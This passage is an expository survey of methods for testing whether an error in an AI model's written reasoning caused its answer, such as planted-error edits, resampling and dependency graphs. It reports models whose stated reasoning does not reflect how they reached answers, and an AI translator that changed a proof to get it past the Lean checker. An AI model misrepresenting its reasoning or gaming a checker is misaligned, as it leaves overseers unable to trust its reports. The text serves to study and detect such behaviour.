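2. Ask the entailment model how probable it is that these facts imply the first step. Suppose it answers 0.8.
3. Keep that step as a premise with probability 0.8, so that it stays in about 80 runs out of 100.
4. Check the next step using only the premises kept in this run, and continue to the end of the chain.
5. Repeat the whole process many times and average the probabilities for each step.

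The score for step $k$ is therefore

$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\left(P_k^{(i)}, C_k\right)$$

where $C_k$ is the step, $P_k^{(i)}$ is the set of premises kept in run $i$, $E$ is the entailment model's probability and $N$ is the number of runs. A low score suggests an error. To get the scores of all $m$ steps within $\varepsilon$ of their exact values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the assessor needs

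$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten steps, 265 runs give a margin of error of 0.1 with 90% confidence. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the entailment model misjudges a step, more runs won't correct the mistake.

The team shows the scores for an omelette recipe on its research blog, DebugML. The context gives the order of the steps and a list of available ingredients, which omits cilantro. The cook can't beat the eggs until the cilantro is in the bowl, so almost everything later in the recipe is unsound.

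| Step | ARES | Check against all earlier lines | Model judging the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack an egg into a bowl | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chop the cilantro | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Add the cilantro to the bowl | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Cook the tomatoes | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Serve the omelette | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Checking each line against all earlier lines caught the missing cilantro but then accepted the step in which the cook carries on, because the oil had already been heated in an earlier, unsound line. Whether the 0.35 for chopping cilantro counts as an error depends on a threshold, which You et al. set using labelled examples that an assessor may not have.

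ARES did best on reasoning chains that the researchers built to contain propagated errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, it had an F1 score of 0.90 on a set of artificial logic puzzles, against 0.63 for the next best method. F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. On two sets of more natural reasoning, ARES was about level with simpler methods (0.640 against 0.643, and 0.708 against 0.699), and with a smaller entailment model, simpler methods beat it on both. The researchers point out that people who label natural traces don't always mark propagated errors, so scores on these sets may understate what ARES can do.

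ARES also can't always distinguish a new mistake from an inherited one. Once it has dropped step 3 of the fraction chain, it should reject step 4 whether the line ends in 20 or 21, because neither version follows from what is left. To separate the two types of error, the assessor has to check each step as if the lines it relies on were true.

### Drawing the graph and striking a step

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) does this with a dependency graph. Like Lee and colleagues' networks, the graph has an arrow from each step to the later steps that use it. For each step, a model picks out the premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A model then checks the step's arithmetic and whether the step follows from those premises alone. If a step passes both checks but one of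 its premises has failed, the step has inherited an error.

Narrowing the context this way helped a good deal. On wrong solutions to school word problems, Llama 3.1 70B recognized 12% of inherited errors when it saw everything written so far, and 58% when it saw only the premises. Narrowing the context also caused more false alarms on correct steps. The better models found about 90% or more of the true premises but also listed some that a step didn't need. Listing an extra premise does less damage than missing a true one, because a missing premise can hide that a conclusion rests on an error.

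In the fraction chain, step 2 uses step 1 and the first given fact. Step 3 uses steps 1 and 2 and the second fact. Step 4 uses step 3, and step 5 uses step 4. To see what depends on the miscopied fraction, the assessor applies, line by line, the deletion that *Franks* requires for a warrant, removing step 3 and then every step that has lost a premise it needs. This removes steps 4 and 5, so nothing supports x = 5. The given facts and the first two steps remain, and they are enough to derive 14.

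A conclusion survives a flawed step if another complete set of premises leads to it. The assessor has to look for such sets herself, because a graph that lists only the smallest set of premises for each step will show just one route.

Striking a step and correcting it can give different results. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|, the size of x without its sign. Striking that line leaves the answer without support, but correcting it still gives 5. One of the physics traces had a similar flaw. The question asked how many of a set of values lie below 14, and the model wrongly argued that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so its count was right. An assessor should report that such an answer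 is unsupported as written but easy to repair.

Even when every inference in the graph is valid, the answer can be wrong if a starting fact is wrong. Chen and colleagues use a trace that dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction is valid, but Hubble was launched in 1990, so the answer is two years short. Their system searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to check the inferences. Many steps also rely on unstated facts, such as that a father is a parent. *VeriCoT* (2025) has a model supply these missing premises so the assessor can see and question them.

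### How often right answers contain wrong steps

The 237 physics traces came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 154 of them reached the right answer. Of those 154, 24 (16%) contained at least one error. In eight, the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or openly repaired. In seven it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that was too small to change the answer or didn't bear on it. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer. Yeadon and colleagues call the errors in those two "load-bearing", but they judged this from the written argument and did not test whether the errors affected the model.

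Other recent figures are higher, though they measure different things. *SEABED* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio recordings, found ungrounded or contradictory reasoning behind 8.7% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's right answers, 15.0% of GPT-Audio 1.5's and 26.1% of those from a smaller model, MERaLiON-3-10B. Another language model classified the reasoning, and humans checked only a small sample. Mang and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They had picked questions that a small model answered correctly only by faulty reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

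Training a model with feedback on individual steps can make wrong steps less common in its right answers. In *Step-KTO* (2025), 27.3% of a small model's right answers to competition problems contained a wrong step before this training, and 19.9% did afterward.

In the older figures from Zheng and colleagues, the share of open 2024 models' right answers that contained a wrong step rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on school word problems to 18.8% on competition problems, and to 32.2% and 51.8% on two harder sets that include Olympiad problems. Their annotators counted a missing justification as an error, while the physicists did not count a plausible claim as false just because the model hadn't proved it. Some of the gap between 52% and 16% may therefore come from different definitions of an error and not from better models.

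### Proofs that can be repaired

A theorem can be true even if its published proof is wrong. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every inference. The agents produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

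The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. One was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* as a key theorem in the classification. The theorem is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. In terms of the graph, they removed a faulty argument and drew new arrows to the same theorem, so the results that rest on it survived.

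Repairs can take much longer. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, an earlier problem with the classification took nine years and a paper of over 1,000 pages to fix. A small slip can also do more damage than a large gap. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of them, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

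A computer-checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the original argument worked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to get it through the checker. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. A reader can use the Lean version to rely on the theorem, but still has to check a particular line of the written proof to know whether that line is sound.

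### Support on the page and causes in the model

Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. The model found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2 that didn't work, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. Its answer, n = 1 only, is correct. In the written reasoning, the answer depends on that examination, which the model never showed. But Arcuschin and colleagues warn that a step can be critical to the written reasoning without being causally important inside the model.

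The model may have been able to produce the answer without its written reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested this on a small model by making it answer competition problems with no working and looking at its 64 most likely answers. For problems where its written solution had jumped to the right result without explanation, the correct answer was among the 64 in 83% of cases, compared with 63% for problems where it had reached the right answer through other faulty reasoning. So the answer was often available without the steps, though this doesn't prove that the model recalled it when writing the solution.

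A line with no arrow to the conclusion can still influence it, since the model reads that line too. In the fraction chain, x = 5 follows from 5x = 9x − 20, but that doesn't show the model got 5 by solving the equation. To find out, someone has to change the equation and see whether the model still writes 5.

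## Editing the written reasoning and watching the answer

A model writes each new token based on all the text so far, so an assessor can edit a line of a trace, such as 5x = 9x − 20 in the fraction chain, and let the model continue from there. She can do this without access to the model's internals, as long as she can supply the beginning of its reply.

### Five kinds of edit

Most of the edits that researchers use come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The team, mostly at Anthropic, gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They collected 100 short traces for each question, edited them, and checked whether the answers changed.

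| Edit | What the assessor does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Cuts the trace after some line and asks for the answer at once | Whether the model still needed the lines after the cut |
| Delete a step | Takes out one line and keeps others | Whether the question and the other lines are enough without it |
| Insert a mistake | Makes one line false and has the model continue | Whether a falsehood at that point reaches the answer |
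| Paraphrase | Rewords lines but keeps their meaning | Whether the answer depends on the exact wording |
| Replace with filler | Puts dots where the trace was | Whether the model needs the words or only more room to compute |

In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%. If it had picked the nearest option, 7.2%, its answer would have stayed the same even though it had followed the mistake, so multiple-choice questions can hide an error's effect.

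The written reasoning mattered much more in some subjects than in others. It changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Reasoning could also affect the answer without making it much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet truncating or corrupting the reasoning changed more answers there than on any other set except algebra.

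Replacing the written reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy, so extra computing time alone does not explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that its wording carries hidden information useful to the model.

The filler edit also gives a simple pass-or-fail score, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defines as

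$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_{\text{dots}} \neq \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original answer and $\hat{y}_{\text{dots}}$ is the answer after three dots replace the entire trace. A trace that scores 1 counts as faithful, which is a generous use of the word. The add-ten program described earlier would score 1, although all the numbers in its working are false. The score shows that something in the trace is load-bearing but not which line, so it is little help with a single flawed step.

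Deleting steps often has little effect on the answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly finished solutions to problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. When they removed some steps and asked for the answer, average accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out the missing steps and continued. A solution can therefore depend on a step even when deleting that step leaves the answer unchanged, because the model can rebuild it. If the deleted step was wrong, the model may also rebuild the mistake.

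### Errors that a model can look up

Yee and colleagues studied what helps a model recover from a planted error in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all long superseded, on four sets of word problems. They took correct solutions, changed a number, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They checked by hand that each error would have led to a wrong answer if the model had followed it. Without that check, a correct answer might mean only that the changed number didn't affect the result.

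A copying error misstates a number that is already in the text, as when the question gives 5 tons of grapes per acre and the trace says 7. A calculation error is a wrong result where the number first appears. A propagated error is a wrong result that the trace has already reused. In one example, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen's $100, but the trace gives her $123 and then uses that to work out what Daisy has. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of copying errors, 79% of calculation errors and 26% of propagated errors.

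The model can correct a copying error by checking the question, but a repeated error looks like an established fact. An assessor who plants a false figure once may therefore underestimate the effect of one that appeared several times in the original trace.

Models recovered more often from obvious errors. When Yee and colleagues added 101 to a number instead of 1, GPT-4's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 79% to 98%. Apparent typos before the error also helped. Replacing ten characters with random ones raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate from 70% to 99%. A clumsy edit can have the same effect, making a flawed step seem less influential than it was.

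The models also differed in how openly they recovered. After small errors on GSM8K, GPT-4 showed its recovery in the text in 51% of cases and reached the right answer without explanation in another 28%. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 3% and 65%. In most of Claude's traces, a reader would have seen a wrong number followed by an unexplained right answer.

### Ignoring, correcting or following a planted step

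Jia and Mu ran a larger version of this experiment in 2026. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. They did not ask for the answer in a separate message because that might prompt the model to start over from the question.

Suppose a trace says "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8", and the researchers change the 3 to 7 and the total to 12. The model might then do one of three things:

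- In silent bypass, it ignores the change and writes that she has 8 apples.
- In self-correction, it points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and recalculates.
- In error propagation, it follows the changed step and writes that she has 12.

They made these edits a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each trace. Some edits changed a number or an arithmetic operation. Others confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, contradicted a fact or added a misleading analogy. For Gemma, this produced 21,238 continuations. The table shows the share of continuations in which each model followed the planted step to a wrong answer on GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks.

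| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The differences correspond to how hard each test was for the model. Gemma's accuracy without any edits was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three tests. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of edit stayed the same, error propagation ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on a set of obscure global facts. DeepSeek's low figure on MMLU also fits the pattern by Jia and Mu's own measure, although they describe it as an exception. In their set-up, DeepSeek scored higher on MMLU (52.4%) than on GSM8K (38.5%), so MMLU was the easier test for it.

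DeepSeek's low rates may be due to training that taught it to check its work, as the researchers suggest. But they edited only the tidy solution that follows the model's long private reasoning, so if that reasoning stayed in the input, the model could have read the correct answer there.

They also changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of edit. Gemma followed 64.5% of these errors, against 3.9% on GSM8K. In a statistical model of all the Gemma results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the model explained, and the kind of edit for 0.8%. The kind of edit could still make a large difference, though. On the same hard arithmetic problems, Gemma followed only 18.6% of the edits that asserted something false in words. An assessor who tried only that kind of edit on these problems could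 easily conclude that the reasoning hardly mattered.

The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people read a sample of 500 continuations, including 35 from BIG-Bench Hard that the automatic rule had marked as error propagation. In 14 of those 35, the model had given the right answer and the software had misread it. In a small random sample from the same test, the readers found error propagation in 6 of 25 cases, compared with 11 under the original labels. BIG-Bench Hard still had the highest rate, but the gap with MMLU was narrower.

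Telling silent bypass from self-correction proved much harder. In one example, the planted step is the false claim that "not(True)" evaluates to True. The model continues with the correct value, False, without mentioning the mistake. It may have detected the error and overridden it (self-correction) or never used the line (silent bypass). Jia and Mu had another language model classify such cases under four differently worded sets of instructions. Among the 15,336 continuations that had reached the right answer, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending only on the wording.

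The human readers agreed with each other on 97.4% of the sample but matched the published three-way labels on only 76%. In most of the mismatches, the readers saw bypass where the paper had recorded self-correction. An assessor can avoid many such mismatches by recording self-correction only when she can quote the line where the model rejects the error.

### When the test finds the printed answer

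In another design, researchers corrupt part of a finished solution, leave the rest in place, and ask the model for the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found a serious problem with this. Solutions in the standard test sets usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the end of the solution corrupts that line too, and the model may just be copying it.

He gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, complete solutions to GSM8K problems. Corrupting the first or middle third of a solution did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third lowered it from 97% to 21%. When he removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop about 19 times smaller. Corrupting the middle third now had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 6 points.

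Garcia also combined correct and corrupted reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often the same model gave the right answer.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model answered nearly every question correctly when the solution ended with the right number, even if the reasoning above it was wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it appeared at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a heading above the question. Qwen 2.5-3B followed wrong answer lines about as often in solutions it had written itself as in solutions from elsewhere.

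Qwen 2.5-3B still needed the steps to work out an answer, although it could copy the answer once that answer was written. When Garcia stopped the model at different points in its own solutions and asked for the answer, it was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three, and 56% after a complete solution.

He recommends three controls for corruption experiments. The question-only control measures how often the model is right with no reasoning supplied. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 6%, so it needed the solutions. If it had scored 95%, its accuracy would have survived almost any edit, and the experiment would not have shown whether the steps mattered. The format check records where the answer appears and repeats the test with that line removed. The all-position sweep corrupts the beginning, middle and end separately, because corrupting only the end can't show whether it matters more than the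 rest.

An assessor has to match the question-only control to the test. Garcia's models had to answer without any working. In experiments like Jia and Mu's, the model can write at any length after the edit, so the control should measure how often it solves the problem when it can write at any length but is given no steps.

Removing the answer line can itself introduce errors. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence in which the model proposed to verify the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence mostly fixed this, but the model's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the answer line. For that model, he relied mainly on the 76 problems it solved in both formats. On those problems, corrupting the last third of the solution did about one-ninth as much damage without the answer line as with it.

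Larger models relied less on the printed answer. In the strictest version of the test, which paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. With the answer line removed, Qwen 2.5-32B got all 100 problems right, and corrupting any third of the solution lowered its score by at most 2 points. Factors other than size also matter, since Qwen3-14B, which is about as large as Phi-4, followed 48% of the wrong lines. Garcia tested no models above 32 billion parameters. The largest current models may be nearly free of the problem, but the format check takes little enough effort to run anyway.

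His criticism applies only partly to Lanham and colleagues. When he reran what he calls their protocol, he left the finished solution in place around the corrupted steps. But Lanham and colleagues had the model write the rest of the trace again after the inserted mistake, so the old answer line was gone unless the mistake fell in the last sentence. The criticism applies more to their truncation test. They note that the last steps almost always state the final answer, so cutting off the end usually removes the printed answer along with the reasoning.

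### Do late errors do the most damage?

It seems natural that early errors should be the worst, because more of the trace rests on them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report the opposite. They placed single errors at different points in correct solutions to mathematics problems, had the model continue, and found that later errors were more likely to spoil the answer. They suggest that an early error often prompts the model to correct itself, whereas near the end the model has committed to its line of thought. Their correction system, ASCoT, therefore checks late steps more strictly. It weights step $k$ of $K$ by

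$$I(k) = w_a e^{\alpha k/K}$$

where the researchers fit $w_a$ and $\alpha$ to the results of their error experiment.

Jia and Mu found the reverse with Gemma. It followed 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the trace, 27.4% of those halfway through and 22.5% of those at three quarters. The rate was higher for early errors partly because they leave more steps in which to go wrong. Among errors with three or four steps remaining, the rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, with no steady trend.

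The two results may differ because "late" meant different things. Jia and Mu made their latest edits about three quarters of the way through the trace. GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, and the last one usually produces the answer. An error there is already a wrong answer, and the model has little or no text left to correct it. Zhang and colleagues had the model continue from the error, so their test differs from the one Garcia criticized, but steps that state the answer could distort its results in a similar way. Their claim would be much more convincing if it held without those steps. For now, an assessor has no good reason to treat a flawed step as more or less serious just because of its position.

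### Planted errors in 13 models

Aravindan and Kejriwal found that wrong arithmetic lowered accuracy much more than missing steps did, which had little effect. When they changed the result of one calculation in a partial solution and cut the solution off there, average accuracy fell by 18 points, with most of the drop coming from small models.

| Model | Accuracy after correct steps | Accuracy after one wrong result |
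|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, a boy has 42 + 14 buttons and gives away half. When the partial solution gave the sum as 54 instead of 56, GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. Gemini 3 Flash was given a different problem with the false line 40 − 7 = 89, called the line a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution for mistakes, then recalculated everything without identifying the wrong line.

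Aravindan and Kejriwal cut the solution before the final answer in the arithmetic test, so the models had no answer line to copy. But they compared corrupted partial solutions only with correct ones and didn't include a question-only control. GSM8K is easy for large models, which can often solve the whole problem again from the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score therefore shows that it can reach the right answer despite the error, but not whether it would notice a similar error in a problem it found difficult. Jia and Mu's results suggest that small models, at least, do worse on such problems.

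The answer printed in the solution helps to explain why accuracy hardly changed when the researchers padded solutions with irrelevant remarks. They suggest that models have learned to filter out noise, but the padded solution in their example still contains the correct final answer, so a model could get that problem right by copying.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and its results depended heavily on the method. It lost 35 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's arithmetic test but followed only 12.4% of planted errors in Jia and Mu's, which used the same set of problems. Aravindan and Kejriwal edited solutions from the test set, while Jia and Mu edited the model's own traces, and the kinds of edits also differed. A published propagation rate is therefore a poor estimate of what a particular error did in a particular trace.

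### What a changed or unchanged answer shows

If the answer changes after an edit, something about the edit affected it, but not necessarily the content of the step. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Ministral 8B a question about squats with an added false remark that the problem's author thought 40 + 5 = 4. The model reinterpreted how the number of squats was supposed to grow and answered 60 instead of the correct 45. The remark changed the answer even though the model didn't use the 4.

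Scoring can also produce changes that aren't real. Aravindan and Kejriwal converted some correct figures into other units, such as minutes into seconds, and counted an answer as wrong if the model finished in the new unit. They warn that many of the questions didn't specify a unit, so some of the answers counted as wrong were correct.

The assessor can guard against such mistakes by making a harmless edit at the same place, such as a paraphrase, and counting how often the answer changes. If correcting the flawed step changes the answer in 30 of 100 runs and rewording it changes the answer in 25, the correction added little to the effect of rewording. Many of these experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating a run does not show how much the answer varies by chance. With this method, when two answers are almost equally likely,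 a trivial change of wording can switch the model from one to the other.

An unchanged answer shows only that this particular edit wasn't enough to change it. The model may have ignored the step, corrected it, copied the answer from another line, or solved the problem again from scratch. Which of these happened matters to someone deciding whether to trust the model's reasoning elsewhere. Sometimes the text the model writes after the edit settles the question, because the model openly rejects the error. If it doesn't, activation patching, which changes the model's internal values instead of its words, may help.

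An unchanged answer is better evidence that a flawed step was harmless if other edits at the same place do change the answer. In the hard arithmetic problems, verbal edits had little effect, but numerical edits had a large effect. An assessor who had tried both would have known that the answer could change and that the verbal edits had not altered what it depended on.

### Planting an error and removing one

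Nearly all these experiments add an error to a correct trace. Someone investigating a flawed trace already has the error and wants to know what would have happened without it, so results from adding errors don't automatically apply.

Experiments with planted errors may make natural errors look less harmful than they are, because the two tend to occur on different kinds of questions. Jia and Mu used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and Yee and colleagues also started from correct solutions. A model's own errors tend to come on questions it finds hard, where it is less able to recover.

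Planted errors are also often lines the model would never have written. Jia and Mu acknowledge this about edits such as "The answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus", inserted into a question about how cells produce energy. A model can spot such a line because it is out of place, while its own mistakes are lines it was likely enough to write. These edits are a more realistic test of errors that come from outside, such as a false search result or a wrong report from another AI system.

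Even plain arithmetic slips may not be typical of the errors models make. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had produced by itself and found that only 7 contained a calculation error that the model then carried forward. They rightly took this as preliminary evidence that errors like the ones they introduced occur naturally, but most of the faulty solutions had gone wrong in some other way.

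A planted error normally comes at the end of the supplied text, and the model writes everything after it. In a finished trace, the later lines may already depend on the mistake, so the assessor should normally cut everything after the flawed step before letting the model continue.

Correcting a step can also give the model help beyond removing the mistake. In the trace that dated the Hubble telescope's launch to 1992, changing the year to 1990 supplies a fact, and the model only has to redo the subtraction. In a hard proof, the corrected line might contain the idea the model had failed to find. If the model then succeeds, the right step would have changed the outcome, but simply removing the wrong one might not have. To test that, the assessor can cut the trace just before the flaw and let the model write its own next step. This also avoids adding words the model would not have used.

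Planting errors gives the kind of evidence *Kungys* requires, which is evidence that such a falsehood has a natural tendency to influence the decision. A lender could add false reports of missed payments to a hundred clean applications and count how often its model then refuses them. The applicant from the earlier example, however, needs to know whether the false report in her own file made the difference. To find out, the lender has to remove the report from her trace, discard everything the model wrote after it, and run the model again.

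## Rerunning the model from the flawed step

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different traces and different answers. The trace an assessor reads is one of many the model could have produced, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to work out what caused an answer.

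In resampling, the assessor keeps the trace up to a chosen line, has the model write the rest, say, 100 times, and counts the answers. To measure how much a flawed step shifts the answers, she resamples from just after the step and again from just before it, where the model may or may not repeat the flaw. Chance determines which line the model writes there, so comparing continuations that contain the flaw with those that don't is much like running a randomized trial.

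Counting how often a line and an answer occur together in ordinary traces can't replace rerunning the model. In one test by Macar and colleagues, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. Traces containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a refusal 99% of the time, but earlier lines had already settled the decision, and the sentence itself had almost no effect.

### Comparing answers with and without a step

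Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned resampling into a measure they call counterfactual importance. For a sentence $S_i$ it is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

where $A$ is the answer the model reaches after writing $S_i$, $T_i$ is the sentence it writes when it restarts just before that point, and $A'$ is the answer it then reaches. The sign $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

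The condition about meaning matters because a restarted model often writes the same thing again. Suppose a flawed line leads to a wrong answer 90% of the time and any other line does so 30% of the time, but the model repeats the flawed line in 80 of 100 restarts. Then 78% of all restarts end in a wrong answer, and the flaw seems to add 12 percentage points instead of 60. Keeping only the 20 restarts that differ in meaning gives a rough estimate of the correct 60 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten such restarts remain.

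They compared meanings with software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Two sentences counted as different if they scored below 0.8. This is a poor test for many flawed steps, because "the product is 190" and "the product is 180" would probably count as the same. An assessor looking at a particular error can instead sort the replacements by hand, based on whether they repeat the error.

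The KL divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that actually follow another. It is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In the earlier loan example, the model refused 97 times and approved 3 times with the false line in place, and refused 65 times and approved 35 times after the correction. With the corrected runs as $P$ and the original ones as $Q$, the divergence is

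$$0.65\ln\frac{0.65}{0.97} + 0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{0.03} \approx -0.26 + 0.86 = 0.60$$

Nearly all of this comes from the approvals, which would greatly surprise anyone who expected only 3 in 100. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.31, so the order matters.

The divergence is useful for ranking hundreds of sentences when a question has many possible answers. For a single flawed step and a yes-or-no outcome, the difference of 32 percentage points is easier to interpret. Its sign also shows whether the step made refusal more or less likely, while the divergence is positive in both cases. If an answer never appears with the step but does appear without it, the divergence is infinite unless the assessor adds a small correction.

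### The 20-bit mistake

One question in *Thought Anchors* was how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model multiplied five digits by four and got 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in four-bit form, and a zero at the front of a number doesn't count, so the right answer is 19.

The model's chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, while it counted the digits, multiplied, and stated that the rule always holds. In sentence 13 it suggested converting the number to decimal instead, and that chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and so needs 19 bits. The model then found that this conflicted with its earlier answer, repeated the arithmetic, and in sentence 66 suggested that leading zeros don't count.

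Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, though a reader would probably credit sentence 66, where the explanation appears. Bogdan and colleagues print five other sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 when restarted. In the two that led to the right answer, the model proposed converting the number, either to decimal or "step by step". In the three that led to a wrong one, it looked at the binary form of the first digit, proposed converting only the first few digits, or wrote that it would think about the conversion process.

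The multiplication in sentence 8 was therefore a flawed step that led the model towards a wrong answer, though the model didn't end up giving one. If the trace had stopped at sentence 11, that step would have decided the outcome. Truncation tests don't show the importance of sentence 13, because the model has to answer immediately after it, before doing the conversion.

### Plans matter more than sums, on average

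For the main experiment, Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem and ran 100 continuations from each sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

Sentences in which the model made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had more influence on the answer than sentences in which it recalled a fact or calculated. A second model showed the same pattern. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a calculation supplies a number the model needs, but once the model has decided to convert to decimal, it will eventually do the multiplication whichever sentence comes next.

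The averages in *Thought Anchors* don't show that arithmetic slips rarely matter, because they combine correct and incorrect calculations. Most calculations in a trace are correct, and a restarted model writes nearly the same line again. When a calculation is wrong, the restarted model may well get it right. The paper says that it did not formally examine error correction.

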